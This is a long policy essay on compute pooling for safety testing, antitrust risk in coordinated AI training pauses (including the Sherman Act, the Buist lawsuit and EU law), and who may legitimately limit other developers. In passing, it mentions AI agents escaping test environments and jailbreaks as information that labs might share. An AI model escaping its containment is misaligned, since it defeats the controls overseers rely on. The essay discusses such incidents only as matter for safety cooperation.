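| Pool for testing | Chips, test environments and evaluators' time | The expense of passing a release gate |
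| Compute for smaller developers | Chip time to train models of their own | Lack of equipment |
| Joint project | A share in one model that replaces the members' rival models | The loss of a separate training run |

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists compute pooling among the ways laboratories could work together on safety. Felstead says it would allow faster and more intensive testing, support smaller laboratories and stop safety work from losing out when resources are short. The paper leaves the terms of any such agreement to later work.

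Sharing computing power for safety testing most closely matches the limit it is meant to offset. Amodei's legislative proposals include independent safety tests and mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. These requirements would add new costs for small developers, which a shared testing pool could cover. A pool could also help under OpenAI's November proposal, which would measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards to pass each threshold. Extra computing power for training would only help it reach the threshold sooner, while help with testing could enable it to pass.

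The most ambitious bargain is a joint project. OpenAI suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that major governments could set up one project for many existing efforts to join. Its alternative was an agreed limit on the yearly growth of frontier AI abilities. Members of a single project have no reason to race one another, although they may still race outsiders.

### OpenAI's promise to help a safer rival

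OpenAI had already made a similar offer about its own work. Its 2018 charter promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but it gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

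It is hard to see how anyone could have invoked OpenAI's charter commitment to stop and help a rival. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that the charter does not explain what makes a project value-aligned or when it is close to AGI. The rival would also have to accept the help, which could turn OpenAI's own decision to stop into an agreement between competitors, with the legal risks of such agreements.

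OpenAI has neither repeated the promise in its newer principles nor openly withdrawn it. In *Our principles*, published on April 26, Altman (2026) set out five principles, none of which includes a promise to step aside. He wrote only that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" before going further. Euronews (2026) reported the omission the next day. Altman promised openness about when, how and why the principles change, but he did not explain the omission or mention the charter. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June with the promise intact.

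OpenAI's promise to help a competitor applies only if that competitor gets close to AGI before OpenAI does, and it may already be too late for that. When OpenAI launched Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*. If Brockman is right, no competitor can now meet the condition. OpenAI could still choose to help one, but competitors can't rely on that.

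OpenAI has also had trouble sharing compute internally. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a new team working on the control of superintelligence. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received that share. Jan Leike, who helped lead the team, resigned that month and wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Even within one company, a promise of compute needs a delivery schedule and someone with the power to enforce it.

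### What 10,000 chips could make up for

Suppose several companies lend a pool of 10,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the users get 40% of that in practice. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so the pool supplies:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is about 6% of a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly what the research group Epoch AI estimated for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. Frontier developers rarely publish such figures for their newest models, so an estimate for 2026 has to start from cost. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) uses a cost of $480 million for Grok 4 and projects about $1.15 billion for the leading run of 2026. It also cites a forecast by Amodei of $5 billion to $10 billion. At Grok 4's price, a dollar buys about 10¹⁸ operations.

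| Training run | Cost | Estimated size | Share supplied by the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, 2025 | $480 million | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 6% |
| Leading run of 2026, projected from past growth | $1.15 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2.6% |
| Leading run of 2026, Amodei's forecast | $5–10 billion | 5–10 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 0.3–0.6% |

These numbers are rough. Cheaper computing would make the 2026 runs larger than the table assumes and the pool's share smaller. Newer chips in the pool would raise its share. If each performed 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, the pool would supply about 6.5% of the middle estimate. Either way, a developer could not use the pool to replace a frontier training run.

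The pool would still be useful for smaller jobs. It is larger than the compute used to train GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023, which Epoch AI estimates at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Each adaptation takes under 1% of pre-training compute, so the pool could adapt a model of the middle size at least twice. It could also run many safety tests. That may be enough compute for a university group or a start-up facing a release gate.

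The pool is a poor substitute for a frontier run that a company has to cancel. At Grok 4's price, the pool is worth about $30 million, while the run it would replace costs more than $1 billion, excluding lost sales. Borrowing another company's data centre after a delay like Anthropic's also would not undo the progress rivals had made in the meantime. And compute is not always what a developer lacks. Abecassis and colleagues observe that Meta had plenty of chips and data but still struggled to reach the frontier, partly because it had too few leading researchers.

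### What a joint project would need

A joint project would have to be far bigger, needing about 385,000 of the chips in the example to finish the middle run in the table within 90 days. Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with considerable AI talent and equipment that cannot on their own keep up with the United States and China. They argue that the cost of running a model grows with the number of users in each country but the cost of training it does not, so countries that share one training run avoid paying for it several times.

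According to the count that Abecassis and colleagues use, the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of about 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips in October 2025, while the United States had 1,079,000. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so all 79,000 together would take more than 14 months to do the same run. The five "gigafactories" that the European Union plans, with at least 100,000 specialised chips each, would take about ten weeks. The project is conceivable if those centres open on time and the United States, which supplies most of the chips, keeps selling them.

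The partnership aims to reach the frontier and perhaps surpass it, so by itself it would add a competitor to the race between American and Chinese developers rather than slow anyone down. Abecassis and colleagues reply that a project without shareholders could put reliability ahead of market share, and that its example would push others to do the same. This is possible, but governments that want military and economic strength from AI feel competitive pressure too. A joint project makes a limit on rival training runs fairer only if the limited developers can join it, and this one would be closed to most of them because they are American or Chinese.

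### Who decides, and who can withdraw the offer?

No industry pool appears to require frontier developers to give others a fixed share of their compute. The nearest arrangement is the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, which began in 2023 with more than $10 million for independent research. The fund gives grants, and its backers can stop paying. None of the Accord's four layers deals with compute.

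AI companies already sell their rivals access to chips. In October 2025, Anthropic arranged to use up to one million of Google's AI chips, a hundred times the pool in the example. Competitors can evidently write detailed contracts for compute when both sides profit, but they have not shown that they are willing to sign similar contracts to compensate a developer for a safety limit.

Public programmes can also provide access to computing power. The US National AI Research Resource would give researchers compute, data and models that they could not otherwise afford. In January 2023, a federal task force recommended that the government spend $2.6 billion on it over six years. The National Science Foundation started a much smaller pilot a year later, largely with donations from companies. California's S.B. 53 provides for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but that provision takes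 effect only when the legislature funds it. In Europe, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a body of the EU and participating countries, lets start-ups and small companies use public supercomputers for free.

| Source of access | Size | Who is eligible | Who allocates it | Can it end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | More than $10 million at launch | Independent researchers | The fund's managers | Yes, if donors stop |
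| US research resource (pilot) | Gifts including $30 million from Nvidia and $20 million from Microsoft | US researchers and educators, and some small firms with federal grants | The National Science Foundation and its partners | Yes, through budget cuts or donors' decisions |
| CalCompute | Not set by the law | Left to a planning consortium | Left to the same consortium | It needs state money to begin |
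| European public computing | About 24,000 chips in Jupiter, the German machine; five gigafactories planned | Researchers, start-ups and smaller companies in participating countries | EuroHPC and the host centres | Each grant expires; closing the programme takes a political decision |
| Court-ordered access | Whatever the order covers | A competitor that wins its case | A court or regulator | Not by the owner while the order stands |

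Publicly funded access to computing power may not last. The American pilot grew out of Biden's executive order on AI and continued after the order ended, but its users had no legal right to it. Europe's offer has a firmer legal basis but provides computing power in small amounts. One standard type of grant allows up to 50,000 chip-hours, compared with 21.6 million in the example's 90-day pool.

These programmes also help different companies from the ones that safety rules limit. S.B. 53 puts its main duties on developers of very large models, while CalCompute is meant for researchers and others who lack equipment. Users of the American and European programmes do not have to give up a training run or a release in return. The programmes make the industry easier to enter, which is worth doing for its own sake, but nobody designed them to compensate developers for holding back.

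### Could a court order the owners to share?

A developer without enough chips might argue that a large data centre is an essential facility, meaning one that competitors must be allowed to use because they cannot build their own. The idea goes back to a 1912 US Supreme Court case about a group of railways that jointly controlled the bridges and terminals every line needed to cross the Mississippi at St. Louis. The court required the group to admit other railways on reasonable terms.

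In 1983, a federal appeals court set out the usual American test for when a monopolist must share a facility, in *MCI v. AT&T*. The monopolist must control the facility and have refused access to it, a competitor must be practically unable to duplicate it, and providing access must be feasible. The Supreme Court stressed in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that it had never endorsed this doctrine, and it has been wary of forcing companies to deal with rivals. European law was also strict after *Bronner* (1998), in which a small newspaper failed to win access to a larger one's home-delivery network. In 2025 the EU's highest court was less strict in a case about Google's Android Auto. It held that refusing access to a platform built for outside companies to use can break the law even if access is not indispensable.

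A start-up seeking compute would struggle to meet the American test. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others all rent out chips, so it would be hard to show that any one of them controls the facility, and charging a high price does not count as refusing access. The Android Auto ruling may help in Europe, since cloud companies build their data centres for outside customers, but the claimant must still show that the owner dominates a market and that the refusal harms competition.

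The argument would be much stronger for a testing centre. If a release gate accepted results from only one facility, jointly owned by the leading developers, a start-up turned away from that facility could not sell its model at all, just as a railway without the bridge could not cross the river. Even then, a court would normally order access at a reasonable price, and the start-up might wait years for the judgment, as MCI did after suing in 1974. Legislators could avoid the problem by writing an access rule into the release gate from the start.

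### Control, dependence and speed

Companies that contribute chips to a pool will want a say in who uses them. They may favour projects that suit their own products, or learn a rival's plans from its application. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that members of their joint project might receive rights in proportion to what they contribute. That is a sensible way to attract contributors, but developers with nothing to contribute would receive the least, even though they most need compensation.

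Contributors could instead hand over a fixed amount of compute for a fixed term, before they know who will apply. An independent body would choose among applicants by published criteria, keep their plans confidential and hear appeals. This would probably reduce donations, since some companies give partly to gain influence. A levy on large training runs could replace the donations, but contributions would then no longer be voluntary.

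Recipients may also come to depend on the pool. The memo by Abecassis and colleagues describes how a country that relies on foreign AI risks having its data copied, its service degraded or its access cut off. A start-up using borrowed chips faces the same risks. Sharing a finished model creates even more dependence if the owner keeps the weights, as when Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable in June. Long contracts, more than one supplier and the right to move work elsewhere would help. Handing over the weights would end the dependence, but nobody could then take back a model that proved dangerous.

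Extra compute can also speed up the race the limit was supposed to slow. A recipient can use the same chips for safety research or to train a stronger model, and if it gets free chips for testing, it can use its own for something else. The allocator can cap the size of any single run, approve projects in advance and inspect usage records. These controls should work fairly well for a pool of chips in one data centre, but much less well for cash or transferable credits.

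Such controls also make the pool less valuable. For a developer that wants to train a frontier model, chips it is not allowed to use for that purpose are only partial compensation. Removing the restriction would improve the compensation, but the limit would stop working. This conflict is mild for a start-up that mainly needs testing but severe for a company that wants to overtake OpenAI.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, suggest a form of pacing that partly avoids this conflict. If automated AI research crossed a danger threshold, companies would move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. The chips would stay in use, so a pause would waste less money. Some of them would be a natural source for a pool lent to outside safety researchers, though Fist and colleagues do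 not specifically propose this. The paper also says that any policy should avoid both penalising cautious laboratories and concentrating power in a few companies. A pool run by the leading developers could avoid penalising cautious laboratories but still concentrate power.

### Compensation is different from permission

Sharing computing power helps fairness most when it covers the same cost that a rule imposes. If the law requires a $5 million examination before release, free examinations put a small developer in nearly the same position as a large one. The free examinations have to be available for as long as the rule is in force, and the large developer must not control the queue for them. If these conditions aren't met, a promise of shared computing power can make matters worse, because legislators may accept a harsher rule on the assumption that small companies will get help.

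Shared computing power helps a developer much less if the rule forbids the work it exists to do. A company that publishes open weights gains little from free chips if it may not publish the resulting model. Free chips also don't resolve the objection of someone who thinks the leading companies are wrong about the danger.

It also matters whether the developer can say no. If a start-up can refuse the chips and carry on training, accepting them along with the limit is an ordinary agreement. If the limit applies either way, the chips are compensation for something imposed on it. Governments that take land for a railway usually have to pay the owner, which makes the taking fairer, but a neighbour who offered the same sum would have no right to take the land. Similarly, a group of AI companies that offered a smaller rival generous access to compute would still need the rival's consent, a law or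 some other source of authority before it could tell the rival to stop training.

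## May competing companies lawfully agree to limit training or release?

Even if every frontier developer agreed to a joint limit, the agreement could be illegal. Competition law (called antitrust law in the United States) forbids rivals from agreeing not to compete, and a shared promise to train more slowly or release later can look like such an agreement. The main American rule, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade".

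### How Section 1 works

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only if at least two separate companies have agreed on something, so it does not cover a company that decides by itself to slow down. An informal understanding counts as an agreement, and a court can infer one from emails, meetings or behaviour that is hard to explain otherwise. Rivals may also copy one another without agreeing to, as neighbouring petrol stations do with their prices. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that such parallel behaviour does not by itself violate Section 1, so a plaintiff has to point to facts that suggest an actual agreement.

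Courts judge agreements between competitors in one of two ways. They treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, as illegal per se (in themselves). If two bakeries agree to charge $5 a loaf, they lose once somebody proves the agreement, and the court will not consider evidence that $5 was a fair price. For most other agreements, courts apply the "rule of reason", under which they weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. Two bakeries that shared a delivery van could argue in their defense that sharing it made their bread cheaper.

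The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can both bring civil cases, and the Justice Department can also prosecute. State attorneys general can sue too. So can private plaintiffs, even if the administration in Washington is friendly to the companies, and those who win receive three times their losses. If 20 million people pay for a chatbot and a six-month slowdown makes each month's subscription worth $2 less to each of them, they lose $240 million and the damages would be $720 million.

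### Why safety may fail as a defence

When oil producers agree to pump less, customers get less oil and pay more for it. Developers that agree to stop training or releasing models also reduce what customers can buy. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause is, in form, an agreement to restrict output. A court that saw it this way would condemn it without considering why the developers had paused. So the agreement's wording and structure matter. Holland & Knight contrast a promise to slow down together with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable.

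Developers could ask for the rule of reason instead. Courts sometimes choose it when they have little experience with a type of arrangement, or when rivals must cooperate for the product to exist. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied it to limits on televised college football because teams cannot play one another without common rules, though it still struck the limits down. That argument is weak for AI because a company can build a chatbot without its rivals' cooperation. Developers would have a better argument that courts have little experience with agreements to pause after a failed safety test.

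Companies that persuade a court to apply the rule of reason might still lose, because of *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics prohibited engineers from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence as "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Under the rule of reason, a court considers how an agreement affects competition, not whether competition is good for the industry, which Congress settled when it passed the Act.

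AI developers would argue, much as the engineers did, that competition makes companies rush and that rushed work is dangerous. Felstead sees some room to distinguish the two cases, because the risks from AI are catastrophic and fall largely on people who never bought anything from the developers. The size of the danger is a real difference, but the harm to outsiders is less of one, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer.

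Antitrust specialists disagree about how far the 1978 decision reaches. In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* published anonymous answers from a panel of specialists. One thought the decision arguably prevents courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition, and feared that allowing this would bring every other social goal into antitrust cases. Another thought the ordinary rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation. A careful lawyer would probably argue that safety is part of a product's quality, since customers buy more of a product they trust. That argument could justify a common test for a particular flaw, but hardly a general slowdown.

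### A pause that begins with a failed test

The most developed plan for a joint pause is *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. It ties the pause to evidence about a particular model instead of a fixed date. Felstead sets out its five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
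3. Other developers receive notice of the failure, and they too stop work on similar models and hold back related research.
4. The developers analyse the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes only when the models meet set safety thresholds.

Suppose developer A finds that its new model can break into hospital networks without human help, and stops work on it. Developers B and C, whose models are similar, hear about the result and stop too, possibly before anyone has tested their models. This is the plan's main safety advantage, because B would otherwise build the same capability a month later. In antitrust terms, however, B has withheld a product because of a problem at A, under an arrangement both had accepted.

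Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. Felstead finds that the legal risk grows as the developers make stronger commitments to one another.

| Version | What binds a developer | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause required by law | A statute or regulation | Very low | The developer is obeying the law |
| Pause under public pressure | Nothing but its reputation | Low | Each developer decides alone |
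| Separate contracts with a shared auditor | Its contract with the auditor | Substantial, but easier to defend | A failure at one company stops work at another |
| Formal pausing agreement | Its contract with its rivals | Highest | Rivals promise one another to reduce supply |

One compromise is a shared auditor. Each developer signs its own contract with the auditor and promises to pause when the auditor reports that any developer's model has failed. The developers never negotiate with one another, and they have little room to manipulate the result for profit because the auditor is independent and uses objective tests. Felstead thinks this could support an argument for the rule of reason. But courts can treat separate contracts with a common partner as a single agreement if the rivals understood that all of them were joining.

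The developers could reduce the risk further if each promised to pause only when its own models fail. The auditor's report on A would then have no effect on B. But this would remove the third step, so the plan would no longer stop B from building what A had just found to be dangerous.

### What makes a pause work also proves the agreement

A pause needs firm commitments, notice of failed tests, verification and some consequence for cheating, because a company could otherwise gain by secretly continuing. Felstead points out that these features also establish that an agreement exists and what its terms are. A contract that fines a developer for training during a pause would be excellent evidence for a plaintiff, as would the inspection reports. Developers that leave these features out have a much better legal defence but little reason to trust one another.

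Legal risk also changes the incentives to agree to a pause. In the earlier example with two developers, a joint pause was worth 6 points to each and a race was worth 3. If each expected legal fees, damages and distraction to reduce the value of a pause by more than 3 points, neither would sign, even if both were certain that the other would keep its word. This could happen even if they did not expect to lose in court. Felstead suggests that a developer's chief lawyer may advise against a pause simply to avoid years of litigation.

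A company can limit its antitrust risk by making its policy depend only on its own models, for example by saying it will stop training if its model fails a certain test. A statement that it will stop if its rivals stop is closer to an offer, and a rival's public reply could look like acceptance. Anthropic's June statement that it would expect to pause if others verifiably did so depends on rivals in this way, which makes it more useful for safety but legally riskier than a policy based only on its own models.

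### Sharing tests and incident reports

Many other kinds of safety cooperation carry far less antitrust risk. Felstead thinks testing one another's models, sharing incident reports and building models together for safety research are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns, and that most such projects would survive the rule of reason. These projects give each company more information and leave it free to decide what to sell.

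The details of an exchange can still create legal risk. If OpenAI tells Google how its agents escaped from a test environment and how to detect the same flaw, it is sharing a technical warning. If OpenAI adds that it will delay its next model until March as a result, Google learns a competitor's plans and may relax its own schedule. Access to an unreleased model can reveal similar information even if nobody mentions a date. A legal analysis on Mondaq advises companies to define each project narrowly, limit sensitive exchanges and keep making their own decisions.

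Shared test methods need the same care. Several developers can agree on how to measure a model's ability to attack computer networks, while each decides for itself what to do with its score. If they also agree not to release any model above a certain score, they have agreed on a joint limit. This makes pacing difficult, because the low-risk forms of cooperation help companies discover a danger at the same time but do not commit any of them to act on it.

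### Amodei's proposal and the request for a waiver

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Amodei proposed a three-part plan. Each company would first admit embedded evaluators, which it can do alone. Frontier developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting training.

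Antitrust law mainly affects the coordination among companies. Holland & Knight explain that companies could coordinate through capability checkpoints, so that a model with a certain ability to exploit software flaws would need specified safety certifications before its developer could continue. Amodei also suggested that companies could limit training compute, the kinds of training runs they carry out, and the use of AI to improve AI. All of these restrict how companies develop their products, and an agreed cap on compute probably comes closest to a classic limit on production.

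Amodei acknowledged the problem and asked for government help. He said the government would not have to attend the companies' discussions but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Such a waiver might offer only limited protection. An agency can explain how it reads the law and promise not to sue, but it cannot create a new exemption, and its promise would not stop customers or state attorneys general from suing. Only Congress could provide full protection. A waiver for conversations would also leave open whether the companies could act together on what they had discussed.

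Altman replied two days later that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The two chief executives may not have disagreed about the law. Altman was writing about building public confidence in frontier AI, and companies can do much of that work alone or through ordinary technical cooperation. Amodei also wanted companies to coordinate on pace, which needed more legal protection.

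Antitrust officials were sceptical of an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said on September 15 that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies might be trying to protect themselves from newcomers. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, thought existing law left enough room for cooperation on safety and promised to meet any frontier laboratory with a concern. Mondaq also quotes two officials from the Biden administration. Lina Khan, who led the FTC, said that existing laws already cover dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, Woodward's predecessor, said that genuine work on safety and security needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it.

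These replies mostly concern work that was already fairly safe legally. None of the four officials said that companies could lawfully agree on a maximum rate of progress. The companies kept asking, and by early October they had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). Such an exemption would go well beyond a narrow waiver for conversations. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse but accepts that safety talks can go ahead if they are structured properly.

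### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed the first lawsuit. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in a federal court in northern California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, making subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide and seek triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

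According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports and contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer that the other chief executives accepted. The plaintiffs cite the waiver request as evidence that Anthropic knew its plan was legally risky, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence that OpenAI went ahead anyway. They also cite OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, who said on September 15 that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

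The plaintiffs accept that AI may need to slow down, and they do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They object to "competitors [deciding] among themselves that competition is too dangerous", an argument that closely follows the *Professional Engineers* decision.

The plaintiffs' hardest task will probably be to prove that the companies had an agreement. Public support for a slower pace is much vaguer than a promise to delay a particular model, and the chief executives had not settled what "slow" would mean. OpenAI had already delayed some training in the summer, before Amodei's essay, because of its own security failure. Lehane's remark is more useful to the plaintiffs because it describes joint work, but work on safety tests would be a much weaker basis for a claim than work on release dates. The vagueness of the companies' promise makes it hard to rely on, but could also be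 their best defence.

The case had not reached these questions by mid-November. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoked arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides instead of a court. The plaintiffs opposed this on October 27 (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge then refused to let SpaceXAI split off, according to a November 16 report (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling does not decide whether the companies made an illegal agreement.

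In a separate lawsuit, four non-profit organisations asked a California state court in November to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or releasing new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. If that lawsuit succeeded, the companies would stop because of a court order, which would not expose them to the claim that the *Buist* plaintiffs are making.

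### Existing ways to get protection

Developers already have several ways to reduce their legal risk. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that these leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. They leave much less room for a joint pause.

| Route | What it offers | Would it protect a joint pause? |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department's present view of a specific plan | Only from the department, and only while its view lasts |
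| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | The rule of reason, and a way to avoid triple damages | Probably not |
| 2014 cybersecurity statement | Reassurance about sharing technical threats | No |
| New guidelines on collaboration | A general explanation of how the agencies judge agreements | Partly, if the agencies choose to address pauses |
| Defense Production Act, section 708 | A legal defence for certain voluntary agreements made with the president's approval | Possibly, if the agreement serves national defence |

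A company that wants a business review letter describes its plan to the Justice Department, which can reply that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Felstead wrote in 2025 that no frontier developer had yet asked for one, perhaps because a refusal to answer would leave it worse off. Woodward's offer of a meeting reduces that risk. The letter would still not bind private plaintiffs, but a request with a precise plan would at least show what the department would challenge.

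The cooperative research statute, first passed in 1984 and extended in 1993, protects joint ventures for experiments, testing and the exchange of research information. Courts must judge them under the rule of reason, and members that notify the authorities risk paying only actual losses, rather than triple damages, if they lose a lawsuit. These protections suit a joint testing project well. But the statute excludes agreements that restrict how members market, distribute or provide their products, so it would not protect a joint limit on releases. It also excludes most restrictions on members' other research, so it probably would not protect a limit on training either. Felstead proposes an exception for pauses that respond to a defined safety risk, last for a limited time and follow a transparent process that others can review.

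In a 2014 statement, the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information, such as the technical signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Congress exempted this kind of sharing from antitrust law in 2015. The same approach would suit information about jailbreaks and escapes by AI agents. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill that would exempt exchanges of "information or assistance" meant to reduce the risks of frontier models. However, release dates and the pace of training are the kind of strategic information that the 2014 statement excluded.

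The agencies also have no up-to-date general guidance on collaboration between competitors. They withdrew their 2000 guidelines in December 2024 and were working on a replacement in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The old guidelines had "safety zones", including one for companies with a combined market share of no more than 20% and one for research projects with at least three independent rivals. An agreement among all the leading AI developers would fit neither zone. New guidelines could describe when the agencies would judge a safety pause under the rule of reason. Most of the Chamber's panel opposed an exemption, but many thought guidance would help, partly because agencies can correct it more easily than Congress can amend a law.

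The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection because it gives participating companies a defence in court, but an agreement under it needs the president's support. In September, President Trump rejected a slowdown, so the Act was of little practical use to Amodei's plan in 2026.

### The European Union

A global pause would also have to comply with EU law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits anticompetitive agreements and "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly coordinate without reaching a formal agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that in March a senior European Commission official made this point about pricing software. An exchange of information can be enough to start a case. If the same reasoning applied to AI, companies that told one another when they planned to train or release models might be at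 risk even if they never promised to wait.

But Article 101 contains an exception that the Sherman Act lacks. A restrictive agreement can be lawful if it improves production or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. In a decision published in 2000, the Commission allowed washing-machine makers to stop producing their least energy-efficient models, taking into account the environmental benefits to society. That agreement is closer to a safety limit than anything in *Professional Engineers*. A pause aimed at one dangerous capability might qualify for the exception, but if all the leading developers agreed to a general slowdown, they would find it much harder to show that it went no further than necessary and left enough competition.

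### Why a law removes most of the problem

A statute could require every frontier developer to stop training when a model reached a specified danger threshold. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, because obeying a binding rule is not a conspiracy, but the least likely one in the near term. The statute could also include the measures that make a private pause legally risky, such as inspections, compulsory notice to other developers and fines for cheating.

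Companies that agree on a limit have antitrust immunity only if the law requires the limit, not if officials merely encourage it. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the Supreme Court held that the government's tacit approval gave oil companies no immunity. The Accord has the president's support but no statute behind it. Its promises about internal controls and auditors carry little antitrust risk, because they don't limit what anyone may train or sell. But if the signatories used their regular meetings to agree on release dates, the president's support would not protect them from a lawsuit.

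Companies can safely ask for such a law together. American courts generally protect joint lobbying from antitrust claims, even when the law would harm competitors. The *Buist* plaintiffs say they do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

Voluntary limits are therefore legally safest when each company sets its own. Agreements that bind competitors are riskier, especially if members also pressure outsiders to comply, for example by jointly refusing to sell them computing power, which a court could treat as an illegal boycott. A voluntary arrangement can spread good tests and warnings quickly, but without government help it cannot safely provide the binding joint pause that Anthropic described in June.

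Congress could help by passing an antitrust exemption instead of a mandate. An exemption would be easier to write, because legislators would not have to define every danger threshold themselves, and willing companies could start while regulators were still learning. But it would only permit companies to pause together, so a developer that preferred to race could refuse to join.

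## Who has the right to set limits for other developers?

Companies that may lawfully slow down together still have no authority over a developer that refuses to join them. David Sacks made a similar distinction in September, in a post daring Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down. He supported their right to hold back their own models but told them to stop pretending they needed evaluators to "police competitors who aren't even at the frontier", as quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). Sacks favours very little regulation, but people who want much more of it can also accept that a company's good reason for limiting itself does not oblige anyone else to obey it.

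### Consent, procedure and results

A limit is legitimate if the people under it have a good reason to accept it, apart from fear of punishment. That reason can come from consent, a fair procedure or good results.

A tenant has to follow a building's rules because the tenant consented to them by signing the lease. That consent counts for much less if the tenant could not have known the rules or had nowhere else to live. A fair procedure can bind people who never agreed to a particular decision. A football team accepts a penalty it disputes because both teams knew the rules beforehand and the referee belongs to neither. Good results can sometimes justify a limit without consent or a fair procedure, as when a stranger takes the car keys from a drunk driver. The philosopher Joseph Raz defended a more general version of this idea, arguing that an authority is normally legitimate if people follow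 their own reasons better by obeying it than by judging for themselves.

| Who limits whom | Consent | Fair procedure | Good results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company limits itself | Complete | Hardly needed | Not needed to justify the limit |
| Signatories limit one another | Covers the terms they signed | Needed for disputes and new terms | Help to persuade companies to join |
| Signatories limit outsiders | Missing | They would have to create one | Enough only for clear and urgent dangers |
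| A legislature limits everyone | Missing for companies that object | Elections, published laws and courts | Needed to show that a particular law is wise |

Anthropic didn't need anyone's permission to delay its own training by six weeks. But it can't consent on behalf of people who never agreed to the risks its existing models create for them.

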